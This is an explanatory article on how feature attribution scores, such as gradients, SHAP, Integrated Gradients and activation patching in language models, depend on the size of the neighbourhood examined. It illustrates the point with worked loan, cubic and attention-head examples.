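# Point-wise, local and global neighbourhoods in feature attribution: why a feature's importance depends on the scale examined

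## What a feature attribution measures, and over which inputs

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's prediction by giving each input feature a numerical score for its importance to that prediction. The features may be the entries on a loan application, the pixels of an image or the words of a text. According to *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025), these scores help people select features, debug models and decide how far to trust them.

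Different methods can give very different scores for the same prediction. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof et al., 2023) reproduces an example from earlier work in which several methods scored the words of one text for their importance to a sentiment classifier. The average rank correlation between the methods was 0.01, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A single text cannot show how common such disagreement is, but the textbook gives a general explanation for it. The methods approximate the model on neighbourhoods of the input that may differ, and they measure the quality of the approximation differently, so two methods can disagree even when both are computed correctly.

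### The model, the prediction and the baseline

Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate the probability that an applicant will repay a loan. The model is a function $f$ of yearly income in thousands of dollars ($x_1$), credit score ($x_2$) and existing debt ($x_3$). For an applicant with features $x = (x_1, x_2, x_3)$, the prediction is $f(x)$, say 0.42. An attribution of this prediction assigns a number to each feature, for example −0.20 to income, +0.06 to credit score and −0.04 to debt.

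These three numbers can only be interpreted relative to a second prediction. If the model's average output over past applicants is 0.60, this applicant's prediction is 0.18 below average, and the attributions add up to that difference: −0.20 + 0.06 − 0.04 = −0.18. The past applicants are the baseline, meaning the reference for the comparison.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, write an attribution method as a function $\Phi(f, \mu, x)$ of the model, the baseline and the explained input. The baseline $\mu$ is a probability distribution over inputs. In SHAP, a method that shares out the credit by a rule from cooperative game theory, $\mu$ is usually the distribution of the training data. In Integrated Gradients, which averages derivatives along a straight line from the baseline to $x$, it is usually a single input. *Interpretable Machine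 Learning* (2021) gives two typical choices of a single input, an all-black image and the mean of a table's columns. Both SHAP and Integrated Gradients have the property of completeness, which the loan example illustrated:

$$\sum_{j} \Phi(f,\mu,x)_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\, f(X).$$

The gradient, the list of partial derivatives of $f$ at $x$, also fits the notation $\Phi(f,\mu,x)$, but it does not depend on $\mu$. Its entries do not generally add up to the difference between two predictions.

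### Three neighbourhoods

Every attribution depends on the model's behaviour over some set or distribution of inputs, which we call the attribution's neighbourhood. This neighbourhood may be point-wise, local or global, depending on the method.

A point-wise neighbourhood contains the explained input and changes to it that shrink to zero. The partial derivative is the standard case:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x) = \lim_{h \to 0} \frac{f(x + h e_j) - f(x)}{h},$$

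where $e_j$ changes feature $j$ and leaves the others alone. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, reach the same quantity from finite changes. They change one feature by an amount $\varepsilon$ and choose the score that best predicts the resulting change in output. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, the best scores tend to the gradient. The derivative is thus exact about a change of no size, and approximate about any change that an applicant could actually make.

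A local neighbourhood has a finite width that somebody has to state. One way is to fix a radius $\delta$ and admit every value of feature $j$ between $x_j - \delta$ and $x_j + \delta$. For the loan applicant this could mean all incomes within $5,000 of her own. In their experiments Bilodeau and colleagues moved a feature by up to a tenth of its range in the dataset, in either direction. The other way is to let inputs count for less as they lie further off. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, give an input $x'$ the weight

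$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,x')^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ is the kernel width. An input at distance $\sigma$ has a weight of about 0.37, and one at twice that distance about 0.02. They multiply this weight by the density of the data, so that an input has to be both near and plausible in order to count.

A neighbourhood is global if the method puts no limit on how far its inputs may lie from the explained one. It might consist of a black image or the whole population of applicants. It is still global if the explained applicant happens to be close to the average. The change from local to global is gradual. As $\sigma$ grows without bound, the localised version of SHAP from Ghalebikesabi and colleagues becomes ordinary SHAP.

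They also give an example in which the three neighbourhoods produce different results. The model has two features, and its output is $2x_2^2$ when $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2^2$ otherwise. With $x_2$ fixed at 2, the output jumps from −4 to 8 as $x_1$ rises above 0. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is zero at both $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_1 = 3$, because the function is flat at those points. Within a radius of 0.2, the output falls by 12 near $x_1 = 0.1$ but doesn't change near $x_1 = 3$. SHAP, with both features drawn from a standard normal distribution, gives $x_1$ the same attribution at both points, because it compares each input with a population that lies on both sides of the jump.

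Ghalebikesabi and colleagues regard this constant attribution as a defect because they think $x_1$ should matter more near the jump. It is a defect if one wants to know what a modest change in $x_1$ would do, but it is correct if one wants to know how this input differs from the population, because being on the positive side makes the same difference at any distance from the jump.

### Two meanings of "local" and "global"

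The literature uses "local" and "global" for two different things, which is why SHAP is commonly called a local method despite that example.

The words "local" and "global" sometimes describe what an explanation is about. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) defines a global attribution as a property of the model only, and a local attribution as one that also depends on the input. A global method would give age one importance score for all patients, while a local method would give it a separate score for each patient. Mucsányi and colleagues use "Why did my loan get rejected?" as their example of a local question. The words can also describe how far the method moves the input, from an infinitesimal change to switching a feature off. Mucsányi and colleagues rightly call this "an independent axis of variation", since all four combinations exist. The gradient explains one prediction using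 tiny changes to the input, while SHAP explains one prediction using large changes. Averaging either of them over a dataset describes the whole model but keeps the size of the changes the same.

SHAP is therefore local in the first sense and global in the second. *VARSHAP* (2025) explains that SHAP-based methods typically simulate a feature's absence by drawing replacement values from that feature's distribution across the entire dataset. They replace the loan applicant's income with the incomes of people quite unlike her, though the resulting number is about her application alone.

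For images, "local" has a third sense. In their textbook, Mucsányi and colleagues discuss a method by Zintgraf and co-workers that replaces a small patch of an image with newly generated content and records the change in the prediction. The method is local in the first sense because it explains one image, but global in the second because the new content may be anything. Mucsányi and colleagues still call it "spatially local" because the patch is small.

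Authors also draw the line between near and far in different places:

- *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations* (2018) uses "local feature importance" for a score built from the derivative alone. The justification is a Taylor expansion, which holds in a small neighbourhood of the input, but the score contains no width for that neighbourhood. It squares the derivatives and rescales them to add up to 100, so the direction of each effect is lost.
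- Bilodeau and colleagues put the gradient together with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs at altered copies of it. All three count for them as approximations near $x$, in contrast to methods with a distant baseline. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues dispute the case of LIME, whose version for tabular data behaved like SHAP in the example with the jump.
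- Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, keep "local" for infinitesimal changes and "global" for effects relative to a baseline, which leaves no place for a region of finite width. Yeh and colleagues adopt this usage and warn that it differs from that of another paper they cite.
- Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, call both LIME and Shapley values for a single prediction local. Their own method is "regional": it divides the input space into regions where the features have similar importance, and applies a global method inside each.

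The three neighbourhoods have no standard names. Mucsányi and colleagues describe the closest equivalent, a spectrum of perturbations that runs from the gradient, through methods that average gradients over a wider range, to switching features off completely.

### Slope and contribution

Attributions also differ in what they measure, which is easy to confuse with the size of the neighbourhood. Some measure a slope, the change in output per unit change in a feature. Others measure a contribution, the part of the difference between the prediction and the baseline output that the method credits to a feature.

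A feature's slope and its contribution can have opposite signs even in a linear model. Let $f(x) = x$, with the explained input at $x = -1$ and the baseline at 0. The slope is +1, since raising $x$ raises the output, but the contribution is $f(-1) - f(0) = -1, since the output is lower at the input than at the baseline. The function is a straight line and behaves the same way at every distance, so opposite signs alone do not prove that a feature's effect changes with scale.

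The same is true of the loan model. Suppose that each extra $1,000 of income adds 0.01 to the estimated probability, and that the applicant earns $30,000 where the average is $50,000. Her income contributes −20 × 0.01 = −0.20, the figure in the attribution above. The contribution is negative because she earns less than average, not because a higher income would count against her. An extra $5,000 would raise her estimate by 0.05.

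Ancona and colleagues have an example in which the two measures reverse a ranking. A linear model predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments:

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2.$$

The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so an investor deciding where to put the next dollar should choose the second investment, which returns almost ten times as much. Suppose the investor has already put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. Relative to a baseline of zero, the first contributes $105,000 to the final capital and the second $10,000. (The paper prints $1,000 for the second, but its total of $115,000 requires $10,000.) The first investment therefore ranks higher by contribution, even though it ranks lower by slope. Both rankings are correct, because slope measures the return on the next dollar, while contribution measures how much of the final capital came from each investment.

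The reversal comes entirely from multiplying each slope by the amount invested. The model is linear, so its slopes are the same in every neighbourhood. Ancona and colleagues present this as a contrast between local and global attribution. Their terms therefore conflate what a method measures with which inputs it uses. For example, they list Gradient × Input as a global method, but its neighbourhood is point-wise, because it multiplies the feature's value by the derivative at $x$ and uses no other derivative.

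In a linear model, small and large changes give the same slope, and Mucsányi and colleagues remark that the spectrum between them collapses into a single point. A similar qualification applies here, because the coefficient $c_i$ of a feature $\phi_i$ is different from its net contribution $c_i\phi_i$. They make this distinction in their textbook, noting that a black pixel, with value zero, contributes nothing however large its coefficient. They add that coefficients are comparable as measures of importance only if the features are uncorrelated and on the same scale. Entering the applicant's income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars would divide its slope by a thousand but leave its contribution unchanged.

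For a model with one feature and a single-point baseline $b$, the two measures and the three neighbourhoods give six quantities:

| Neighbourhood | Slope | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Point-wise | $f'(x)$ | $f'(x)\,(x-b)$ |
| Local | $\dfrac{f(x+\delta)-f(x-\delta)}{2\delta}$ | $f(x)$ minus the average of $f$ over the region |
| Global | $\dfrac{f(x)-f(b)}{x-b}$ | $f(x)-f(b)$ |

The local contribution in the table is the one that Ghalebikesabi and colleagues use, with the surrounding region as the baseline. It goes to zero as the region shrinks, because the prediction and the average around it become equal. The local slope instead tends to the derivative, wherever the derivative exists. In a supplement to their paper, they make the same distinction between two kinds of tool that are both called local. One kind fits a simple model near $x$, and if that model is linear, its coefficients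 are slopes. The other records how the output at $x$ changes when values from a reference distribution replace those of some features, which gives contributions.

To tell whether distance matters, one has to compare entries within a column. Dividing a contribution by the displacement $x - b$ gives the average slope between the baseline and the input. For $f(x) = x$ this is −1/−1 = +1, the same as the derivative, so the apparent conflict disappears. For a curved function such as a cubic, the average slope can be negative where the derivative at $x$ is positive, and this disagreement is due to scale.

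## How a feature's effect can change sign with distance

A feature's effect changes sign with distance in the single-feature model $f(x) = x - x^3$. Suppose the explained input is $x = 0$, where the output is 0. The derivative, $1 - 3x^2$, is +1 there. Raising $x$ from 0 to 0.5 raises the output by 0.375, but raising it from 0 to 2 lowers the output by 6. Extrapolating from the derivative at 0 would give a rise of 2 for the larger step, which is wrong in both direction and size.

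### The length of the step

A derivative describes only infinitesimal changes, as *Attributions Beyond Neural Networks* (2022) cautions, but people read it as the effect of some actual change. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, point out that computing a derivative requires no step size but interpreting it does. They recommend replacing it with the forward difference $f(x+h) - f(x)$, which is exact for the chosen step $h$. Dividing by $h$ gives the slope of the secant, the straight line through the two points:

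$$\frac{f(h) - f(0)}{h} = 1 - h^2.$$

This slope is positive for steps shorter than 1 and negative for longer ones. The output peaks earlier, reaching 0.385 at $x = 1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.577$. Between 0.577 and 1 it is falling but still above its starting value. The feature's effect therefore changes sign at 0.577 when measured for a small further increase, and at 1 when measured over the whole step.

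The forward difference, however, ignores everything between the two end points. At $h = 1$ it is zero, although the output rises and falls between them. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore pair it with a measure of non-linearity modelled on $R^2$, the statistic for how well a line fits data. The measure compares the squared distance between the function and the secant with the squared distance between the function and its own mean along the step. It equals 1 when the function is straight. For the cubic, it is about 0.91 at $h = 0.5$ and −0.59 at $h = 2$, where the secant describes the function worse than a constant would.

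### The way of averaging

A method that looks at a whole region has to condense many slopes into one number, and the reversal point depends on how it does this. Take the interval from $-r$ to $r$, with every value equally likely. The mean derivative over it is

$$\frac{1}{2r}\int_{-r}^{r} (1 - 3t^2)\,dt = 1 - r^2,$$

which is zero at $r = 1$. Another way is to fit a straight line to the outputs by least squares and take its slope. The mathematician Cornelius Lanczos used this to estimate derivatives, as *Differentiation by integration using orthogonal polynomials, a survey* (2011) recounts. In the continuous form that appears in *PDE Identification Using Noise Adaptive Differentiation in Strong Form (S-IDENT)* (2026), the slope is

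$$\frac{3}{2r^3}\int_{-r}^{r} t\,f(t)\,dt = 1 - \frac{3r^2}{5},$$

which is zero only at $r = \sqrt{5/3} \approx 1.29$. At $r = 1.2$ the mean derivative is −0.44 and the least-squares slope is +0.14. The function, the explained input and the region are the same in both calculations. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe the difference as one of loss function: the mean derivative is the best linear fit to the model's gradients, and the least-squares slope is the best linear fit to its outputs.

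The least-squares slope reverses later because it is also an average of derivatives, but an unequal one. Kunievsky (2025), in *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World*, restates a theorem of Yitzhaki's that gives the weight of the derivative at each value $t$ of a feature $T$:

$$w(t) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[T - \mathbb{E}[T] \,\big|\, T > t\big]\,P(T > t)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}.$$

The weights add up to 1, are highest at the mean of $T$ and fall to zero at the edges of its range. For the uniform interval, they are $3(r^2 - t^2)/(4r^3)$. The cubic's derivative is most negative at the edges, where these weights are smallest, so the interval must be wider than with equal weights for the average to be negative.

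Under Gaussian noise the two averages coincide. If $T$ has mean 0 and standard deviation $s$, both are equal to $1 - 3s^2$, with a reversal at $s = 0.577$. The reason is Stein's lemma, an identity for the normal distribution. The normal density $p$ satisfies $p'(t) = -(t/s^2)\,p(t)$, so integration by parts gives

$$\mathbb{E}[f'(T)] = \int f'(t)\,p(t)\,dt = \frac{1}{s^2}\int t\,f(t)\,p(t)\,dt = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(T, f(T))}{s^2}.$$

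The left side is the mean derivative. The right side is a covariance divided by a variance, which is the least-squares slope. For a normal variable, Yitzhaki's weight $w(t)$ is the variable's density. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) uses the lemma with any number of features to prove that SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME have the same expected output.

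The mean derivative reverses at a standard deviation of 0.577 for both the uniform interval and the Gaussian. The reversal points of 1 and 0.577 differ only because $r$ is half the length of an interval and $s$ is a standard deviation, and a uniform distribution on $[-r, r]$ has standard deviation $r/\sqrt{3}$. The least-squares slopes do differ. For any distribution centred on 0, the slope is $1 - \mathbb{E}[T^4]/s^2$, and the fourth moment $\mathbb{E}[T^4]$ is $3s^4$ for the normal distribution but only $1.8s^4$ for the uniform one, which has no tails. On a uniform interval the least-squares slope therefore stays positive up to a standard deviation of 0.745. This agrees with *Residualised Treatment Intensity and the Estimation of Average Partial Effects* (2025), which gives the general result that, for a polynomial of order $M$, the regression slope equals the average derivative if the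 regressor's moments match those of a normal distribution up to order $M+1$, which for a cubic means up to the fourth.

The sign changes at yet another distance if one compares average outputs instead of slopes. Bilodeau and colleagues do this to define recourse, which means changing one's own features to get a better decision from a model. They test whether the mean output over the upper half of a region, from $x$ to $x + \delta$, exceeds the mean over the lower half. For the cubic, the difference is $\delta - \delta^3/2$, which stays positive until $\delta = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. At $\delta = 1.2$, increasing $x$ is therefore still the better direction by this criterion, although increasing it by the full 1.2 would lower the output.

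### Baselines and backgrounds

With a baseline at −2, where the output is 6, the contribution is $0 - 6 = -6$ and the average slope is −3. With a baseline at +2, where the output is −6, the contribution is +6, but the average slope is still −3. Because the slope is the same for both baselines, its conflict with the derivative of +1 is a real reversal.

A uniform background on $[-2, 2]$ gives a contribution of 0, because the outputs on either side of the explained input cancel. *VARSHAP* warns that attributions computed against the whole dataset can fail to reflect the model's behaviour around the explained input. Here the contribution does not reflect that behaviour at all, since the functions $x$, $-x$ and $x - x^3$ all receive 0. The mean derivative over the same background is −3, so one could correctly report a positive, zero or negative number for the same feature.

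The table lists the values for the cubic at $x = 0$. "Width" means $h$, $r$, $\delta$, $s$ or the distance $b$ to the baseline, depending on the formula.

| Quantity | Formula | Width 0.5 | Width 2 | Sign changes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative | $1$ | 1 | 1 | never |
| Change in output over a step $h$ | $h - h^3$ | 0.375 | −6 | 1 |
| Secant slope over a step $h$ | $1 - h^2$ | 0.75 | −3 | 1 |
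| Mean derivative, uniform on $[-r, r]$ | $1 - r^2$ | 0.75 | −3 | 1 |
| Least-squares slope, uniform on $[-r, r]$ | $1 - 3r^2/5$ | 0.85 | −1.4 | 1.29 |
| Upper-half mean minus lower-half mean | $\delta - \delta^3/2$ | 0.4375 | −2 | 1.41 |
| Mean derivative and least-squares slope, Gaussian | $1 - 3s^2$ | 0.25 | −11 | 0.577 |
| Contribution, baseline at $-b$ | $b - b^3$ | 0.375 | −6 | 1 |
| Average slope from the baseline at $-b$ | $1 - b^2$ | 0.75 | −3 | 1 |
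| Contribution, uniform background on $[-r, r]$ | $0$ | 0 | 0 | never |

### When the sign cannot change

A function need not be linear for a feature's effect to keep the same sign at every scale. It is enough that, throughout the region, the output never falls as the feature rises while the other features stay fixed. Every secant slope in the region is then positive or zero, and so is every average of derivatives with non-negative weights. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2024), in *Dynamic Causal Effects in a Nonlinear World*, insist on non-negative weights when they estimate the effects of economic shocks, because these weights rule out a "sign-reversal", in which the average has the opposite sign to every effect in it.

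The slopes considered so far can therefore differ in sign only if the derivative takes both signs within the region, but this condition is not sufficient. For example, the cubic's derivative is negative beyond 0.577, yet the secant slope stays positive until the step reaches 1.

If a function never falls, its slope cannot turn negative at any distance, but the size of the slope can still change. The function $x^3$ never falls, yet its derivative at 0 is zero and its secant slope over a step of 2 is 4. Decision trees are an extreme case because their output is constant except at jumps. Scholbeck and colleagues fit a tree to a quadratic relationship and find a derivative of zero at $x = -2.5$, although a step of 1 crosses a jump and changes the prediction. Jumps also break the equality between the mean derivative and the least-squares slope under Gaussian noise. For a model that jumps from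 0 to 1 at the explained input, the mean derivative is zero for every noise standard deviation $s$, while the least-squares slope is about $0.4/s$. Agarwal and colleagues state Stein's lemma for functions that have a derivative almost everywhere. A step function meets that condition, but the integration by parts behind the lemma also requires a function without jumps.

The protection also fails if the fitted curve is more flexible than a line. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller note that a regression with higher-order terms can give some derivatives a negative weight. For example, a function on $[-1, 1]$ that is −1 below −0.9, 0 in the middle and 1 above 0.9 never decreases, but its least-squares cubic has a slope of about −0.48 at 0. For $x - x^3$, a cubic does better than a line because it reproduces the function exactly, so its slope at 0 is the correct +1 at every width.

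### How far the sign of the derivative holds

If the function is smooth, its second derivative limits how quickly the slope can change. Let $M$ be the largest absolute value of $f''$ between $x$ and $x + h$, with $h$ positive. At a distance $t$ from $x$, the slope differs from $f'(x)$ by at most $Mt$. The secant slope is the average of these slopes as $t$ runs from 0 to $h$, and the average of $Mt$ is $Mh/2$, so

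$$\left|\frac{f(x+h) - f(x)}{h} - f'(x)\right| \le \frac{Mh}{2}.$$

The secant slope keeps the sign of the derivative as long as $Mh/2$ is smaller than $|f'(x)|$. For the cubic at 0, $M$ is $6h$, so the bound is $3h^2$, three times the actual gap of $h^2$ between the secant slope and the derivative. The bound guarantees a positive secant slope for steps up to 0.577, but the slope stays positive for steps up to 1. No smaller multiple of $Mh$ would bound the gap for all functions, because the quadratic $x - Mx^2/2$ has a gap of exactly $Mh/2$ at 0.

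An estimate from a region that extends equally far on both sides of the input is usually closer to the derivative than a one-sided estimate, because the leading errors on the two sides cancel. *Differentiation by integration with Jacobi polynomials* (2010) gives the error of Lanczos's slope as of order $h^2$, where the one-sided bound is of order $h$. This difference does not appear for the cubic at 0, because its second derivative there is zero. At $x = 0.5$, where the derivative is 0.25, the secant slope is $0.25 - 1.5h - h^2$. It turns negative when an upward step exceeds 0.15 or a downward step exceeds 1.65. The mean derivative over a symmetric interval is $0.25 - r^2$, which changes sign at $r = 0.5$. A statement that a feature's effect reverses at some distance is therefore incomplete without the input being explained and the direction.

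The bound is of little use for many neural networks. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, are piecewise linear. Their second derivative is zero wherever it exists, and their slope changes only at kinks. Suppose the slope is +1 up to $x = 0.1$ and −3 beyond it. At $x = 0$ the derivative is 1 and the second derivative is 0, as they would be for a steady rise, yet increasing $x$ by more than 0.133 lowers the output. If the explained input lies on the kink, the function has no derivative there, and the least-squares slope tends to the average of the slopes on either side, here −1. *PDE Identification Using Noise Adaptive Differentiation in Strong Form (S-IDENT)* credits the general result to Groetsch.

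### Interactions

With more than one feature, a feature's effect can change sign even if the model is linear in each feature separately. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, and let the explained input be $(1, 1)$. The slope in $x_1$ is $x_2$. While $x_2$ stays at 1, raising $x_1$ raises the output at the same rate over any distance, so varying one feature at a time from this input cannot reveal a reversal.

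Now take $(0, -3)$ as the baseline. With $x_2$ at −3, raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 3. With $x_2$ at 1, the same change raises it by 1. Averaging the two cases gives $x_1$ a contribution of $(-3 + 1)/2 = -1$, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give the same value. The contribution of $x_2$ is +2, and the two add up to the difference between the outputs, $1 - 0 = 1$. Since $x_1$ is 1 above its baseline value, −1 is also its average slope, which is negative because the average includes cases where $x_2$ is negative.

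Such a reversal requires the average of $x_2$ to change. If a method adds independent noise with mean zero to both features, the average of $x_2$ remains 1 and so does the mean slope in $x_1$, however wide the noise. In an additive model, $f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2)$, even a shift in $x_2$ would leave the slope in $x_1$ unchanged. When several features move, the slope is therefore guaranteed to stay positive only if the output rises with $x_1$ at every value of the other features in the region.

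A line fitted to real data points near the input can still give a feature's coefficient the wrong sign. Kunievsky shows that a coefficient in a regression on several features is a weighted average of derivatives if that feature depends linearly on the others. Otherwise, the coefficient generally contains a bias term, which can be large enough to change its sign. Sampling noise independently for each feature avoids this problem because the sampled features are then unrelated.

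Interactions can also make a feature's average effect zero. If $x_2$ is 1 for half of a dataset and −1 for the other half, the slope of the product $x_1x_2$ with respect to $x_1$ equals $x_2$, so it averages zero. Scholbeck and colleagues warn against concluding from such an average that the feature has no influence, and propose averaging separately within parts of the feature space where the effects are similar.

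## Point-wise neighbourhoods: gradients and their use inside language models

The gradient is the simplest attribution with a point-wise neighbourhood, and it takes little compute for a neural network. One forward and one backward pass give the scores of all features, while changing the features one at a time takes a separate run for each, as Zhang, Han and colleagues point out. Saliency maps are pictures that show the absolute value of the derivative for each pixel of an image. Ancona and colleagues leave them out of their comparison because the absolute value hides whether a pixel counts for or against the predicted class.

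Gradient × Input multiplies each derivative by the feature's own value. The product estimates the feature's contribution relative to a baseline of zero, which is how much the output would fall if the feature were set to zero. The estimate assumes that the slope stays constant between the feature's value and zero, so it is exact for a linear model. For the cubic $x - x^3$ at $x = 0.7$, the derivative is −0.47 and Gradient × Input is −0.33. But setting the feature to zero would lower the output by 0.36, so its true contribution is positive.

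In a network with only ReLU units and no bias terms (constants added inside each layer), the Gradient × Input scores sum to $f(x) - f(0)$, which is completeness for a zero baseline. This holds because multiplying the whole input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so the slope along the line from zero to $x$ is constant. The individual scores can still be poor estimates of the effect of setting a feature to zero. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and both its derivatives are 0 at the input $(1, 2)$, so both scores are 0, yet setting $x_2$ to zero raises the output to 1.

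### Small changes and larger ones

The gradient's error vanishes faster than the change it predicts. For a function that is differentiable at $x$,

$$f(x + h) = f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot h + r(h), \qquad \frac{r(h)}{\lVert h \rVert} \to 0 \text{ as } h \to 0.$$

Gradients can accurately predict the effects of small enough changes. For the cubic at 0, the gradient's prediction is about 1% too high for a step of 0.1 and 0.01% too high for a step of 0.01. Gradient predictions are also accurate when several features change slightly together, because an interaction such as $x_1x_2$ adds an error equal to only the product of two small changes.

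How small a change must be for the gradient to predict its effect accurately depends on the function, and can't be determined from the gradient alone. Changing a model's predictions in any way outside a tiny region around the loan applicant would leave the gradient at her data the same. Two such models might still differ in how $5,000 more income would affect her prediction.

### Saturation

A function saturates where it levels off after a steep rise. Suppose the bank's estimate of the probability of repayment is the logistic function $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ of a score $z$, that each extra $10,000 of debt lowers $z$ by 1, and that the bank lends if $p$ is above 0.5, which means $z$ above 0. An applicant with $z = 6$ has $p = 0.9975$. The derivative of $p$ with respect to $z$ is

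$$p(1 - p) \approx 0.0025,$$

a hundredth of its value at the threshold, where it is 0.25. Now let the applicant take on another $80,000 of debt, so that $z$ falls to −2. The gradient predicts a fall in $p$ of $8 \times 0.0025 = 0.02$, to about 0.98. The actual probability is 0.12 and the bank refuses the loan. The real fall of 0.88 is about 45 times the predicted one.

Explaining $z$ instead of $p$ removes the error here, because $z$ is linear in debt. If $z is linear in all features, saturation at the output also preserves their ranking, since it shrinks every derivative by the same factor. But if a single feature saturates inside the model, explaining $z$ does not remove the error, and the ranking can change. An example is $\sigma(x_1) + 0.01\,x_2$ at $x_1 = 6$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The derivative for $x_2$ is four times as large as the one for $x_1$, but lowering $x_1$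 by 8 reduces the output by 0.88, while lowering $x_2$ by 8 reduces it by only 0.08.

### Kinks and rapidly varying gradients

In a ReLU network, the gradient predicts every change exactly up to the next kink, but beyond it the slope can take any value. The function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At $x = 2$, the gradient and Gradient × Input are both zero, even though setting $x$ to zero would change the output from 1 to 0. The logistic curve has a small slope and some curvature at $z = 6$, but this function's derivatives of every order are zero at $x = 2$, so no measurement at that point alone can distinguish it from a constant.

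Slopes that vary rapidly cause the opposite problem, a large gradient where the output changes little. The function $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, but its derivative swings between −9 and 11. At $x = \pi/1000$ the derivative is −9, yet increasing $x$ by any amount greater than 0.01 raises the output.

Image classifiers seem to have this problem. In 2017, Ancona and colleagues removed random sets of pixels and compared the change in output with the sum of the pixels' attributions. On Inception V3, a large image classifier of the time, all the gradient-based methods predicted the sign of a pixel's effect poorly, and their maps were noisier than maps made by covering parts of the image. These methods included Integrated Gradients, which averages slopes along a path, so using the slope at a single point cannot be the only cause.

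### Reading a derivative as a one-unit change

Statisticians often report a derivative as the effect of raising a feature by one unit. Scholbeck and colleagues illustrate the resulting error on a curved prediction function by following the tangent at $x = 0.5$ to $x = 1.5$. The error is almost as large as the actual change in the prediction. For the cubic $x - x^3$, the derivative even has the wrong sign. It is +0.25 at $x = 0.5$, but the output falls by 2.25 over the next unit.

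How accurately the derivative predicts the effect of a one-unit change depends on the unit. If the feature were recorded in thousandths, one unit would be a step of 0.001, and the derivative would predict its effect to within 1%. This does not help someone who wants the effect of the original step. In Scholbeck and colleagues' example of body weight, a question about one kilogram requires a step of 1,000 if the data are in grams. Multiplying the derivative by 1,000 gives the same error as using the derivative per kilogram.

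### Patching the activations of a language model

Researchers who study the inner workings of language models face the same choice between slopes and finite changes. As a model processes a prompt, its components compute intermediate values called activations. These components include neurons and attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. Researchers can treat the activations as features and use feature attribution to find the components that matter for an output.

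Activation patching does this by replacement. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, describe it with two prompts, a clean one on which the behaviour occurs and a reference prompt. In one of their pairs, the clean prompt names the city Barcelona and calls for the country, Spain, while the reference prompt names Beijing. The researcher runs the model on the Barcelona prompt, overwrites one activation $a$ with its value $a'$ from the Beijing prompt, and recomputes everything downstream. The effect is

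$$\Delta = M(a') - M(a),$$

where $M$ is a score such as the log-probability of the correct answer, as a function of this one activation with the rest of the input held fixed. The reference activation plays the part of the baseline, and $\Delta$ is the component's contribution with the sign reversed. Nothing keeps $a'$ close to $a$, so the neighbourhood is global.

Each component needs a run of its own. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), by Kramár and colleagues' count. Attribution patching, which the researcher Neel Nanda introduced, estimates all these effects from one gradient. Let $\delta = a' - a$ and move the activation along the straight line $a + t\delta$ as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the score changes at the rate $\nabla M(a + t\delta)\cdot\delta$, and therefore

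$$\Delta = \int_0^1 \nabla M(a + t\delta)\cdot\delta\,dt \;\approx\; \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta.$$

The integral is exact for a smooth $M$. The approximation uses the gradient at the start of the path for the whole path. Two forward passes give $a$ and $a'$ for every component, and one backward pass gives the gradients. If $a' = 0$, the estimate is Gradient × Input with the sign reversed. In their survey of methods, Zhang, Han and colleagues therefore group attribution patching with Gradient × Input, and they group direct interventions on components with occluding image regions.

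### How attribution patching misses components

An attention head assigns weights to earlier positions with a softmax, a function that turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Each score is the product of a query vector from the current position and a key vector from the earlier one. Kramár and colleagues observe that when only one key varies, its weight is a logistic function of its score, so the calculation for the loan applies unchanged. Suppose a head puts 0.9975 of its weight on one position, and a patch to the key lowers the relative score from 6 to −2. The weight falls to 0.12, but attribution patching predicts 0.98. The key therefore looks unimportant, although replacing it moves most of the head's attention to other positions. In Pythia-12B, a 2023 language model, many of the important components that attribution patching missed were keys and queries whose replacement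 changed the attention weights considerably.

A component can also affect the output by two routes that nearly cancel. If its direct effect is 1.00 and its indirect effect, through later layers, is −0.90, the total is 0.10. An estimate of −0.99 for the indirect effect is 10% off, but it makes the estimated total 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

Underestimates of this kind do more harm than overestimates. Researchers usually use activation patching to check the components that attribution patching ranks highest, which catches overestimates, but components with low estimates are never checked.

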